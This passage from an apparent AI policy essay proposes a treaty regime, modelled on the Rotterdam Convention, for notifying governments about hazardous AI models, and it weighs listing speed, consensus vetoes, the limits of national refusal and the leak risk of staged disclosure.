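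Inherited listings handle the large number of modified versions by requiring whoever wants an exemption to show that it is justified. A firm that thinks its medical version of Quillfen-3 is safe could run the standard test and register the result. If it did nothing, its customers would still receive the original warning and precautions. Some of those warnings would be unnecessary, which is a real drawback, but most of the precautions impose little burden.

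Inheritance doesn't help when a firm turns a harmless model into a hazardous one, because the original model has no listing to pass on. To identify these models, the regime would need the testing and reporting duties that Williams and colleagues discuss. They warn that such duties could burden small firms and hold back innovation, and suggest limiting them to the developers most likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level. A regulator might start with firms that train models on software attacks or dangerous biology, and leave alone those that train models to draft letters.

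### Treaty conferences are too slow

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the median model to top Epoch's capability index stayed there for about seven weeks. At that pace, about 15 models would take the lead in the two years between Rotterdam conferences. Even after a listing, governments have nine months to reply, and the lead would change more than five times in that period.

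A model doesn't become safe when another overtakes it. An open-weight model that can attack networks will still be able to do so two years later, and people will still have copies. The seven-week figure shows how quickly a list would fall behind the newest hazards, but its old entries would stay useful for longer.

A conference could decide which capability levels call for a notice and review those levels at each meeting, while the expert body applied them week by week to decide which models to list. Some of the treaty proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review provide for faster revision of technical limits. One would have the parties meet at least once a year to review its computing threshold, and other researchers argue for changes as often as every couple of months.

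Governments may hesitate to give up control over listings, especially when a listing could hurt one of their own companies. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report that critics have accused Russia of blocking updates to its control lists. If an AI regime also required consensus, every country with a large developer would have a veto. A compromise would be to let the conference overturn a listing by a large majority but not delay it.

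The expert body would make more mistakes than a conference that deliberates for years. The requirement for a second test, the six-month expiry and the right to an early review would limit the damage but not prevent all of it, since a small developer could lose most of its customers within a month of a false alarm.

### A refusal may not protect the country that refused

When a country refuses a pesticide and enforces the refusal, its farm workers are mostly safe from it. Refusing an AI model gives much weaker protection. If Kenya refuses Quillfen-3 and Ghana accepts it, a criminal in Ghana, or someone in Kenya with a private copy, can still use the model to attack a hospital in Nairobi.

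Consent is still useful when the user bears the risk. A government might refuse a model for its health service because the model's output includes made-up facts or because attackers can hijack agents built on it. The harm in these cases comes mainly from adopting the model, so refusing it can prevent that harm.

The regime should treat every country as a possible victim of attacks from outside, whatever the country replied. This is why the sample notice includes instructions for organisations that don't use the model. Unlike an import response under the Rotterdam Convention, a refusal should not stop further notices, because a country that has refused a model still needs to know when someone finds a new way to attack with it.

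Some governments will understand the warning but have nobody to carry out the repairs. In their reply, they could ask the developer to help find weaknesses in their hospitals and power grids, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest for the United States. Anthropic did something similar for selected organisations with Claude Mythos Preview. A developer would have less reason to help a country that buys nothing from it, so the regime would have to make this help a condition of release or find other funding for it.

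### Telling attackers what to look for

A notice about an AI model can reveal a capability that criminals had not noticed, whereas most people who might misuse paraquat already know what the label on the drum tells them, that it is poisonous. O'Brien and colleagues argue that early warning works only if malicious people either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can get the model, so defenders depend entirely on attackers not knowing about the capability.

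Staged disclosure uses that period to make repairs, but the notice becomes harder to keep secret as more people receive it. Suppose each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With 50 recipients, the chance that nobody leaks it is about 61 per cent. If the coordinator wrote to one office in each of the Rotterdam Convention's 167 parties, that chance would fall to about 19 per cent. A notice sent to every government is therefore close to public, and the coordinator should write it on that assumption.

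Attackers may also find the capability themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 10 per cent each week. The chance that they have not found it is then 66 per cent after four weeks but only 28 per cent after twelve, so a long delay mainly keeps the warning from honest people. The limit on delay should therefore depend on how quickly defenders can make repairs and how soon attackers would find the capability without the warning.

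The coordinator can also share the precautions without the method. This works well for software flaws, where the maker can often issue an update within weeks and the public notice can refer to it. Even if the coordinator discloses only that a model's refusals are weak, attackers learn that an attempt is worthwhile, though anyone may learn as much by trying the model for a few hours.

Biological hazards are harder to handle because they take longer to fix. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, researchers find that a biological design tool could produce dangerous sequences that DNA suppliers' checks would miss. A public notice after 30 days might come before the suppliers had developed better checks. The coordinator could extend the private stage for such cases and tell downstream firms only to restrict access and call for instructions. Firms would then have to act without seeing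 the evidence, which they may be unwilling to do for long.

Telling defenders first also requires deciding who counts as a defender. O'Brien and colleagues mention the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as a possible partner for sharing information. If the early stage included only rich allies, poorer countries would learn of each danger last, which would repeat the double standard that led to prior informed consent for chemicals. Including a cyber response team from every region in the seven-day stage would add only a handful of recipients, so it would barely increase the risk of a leak.
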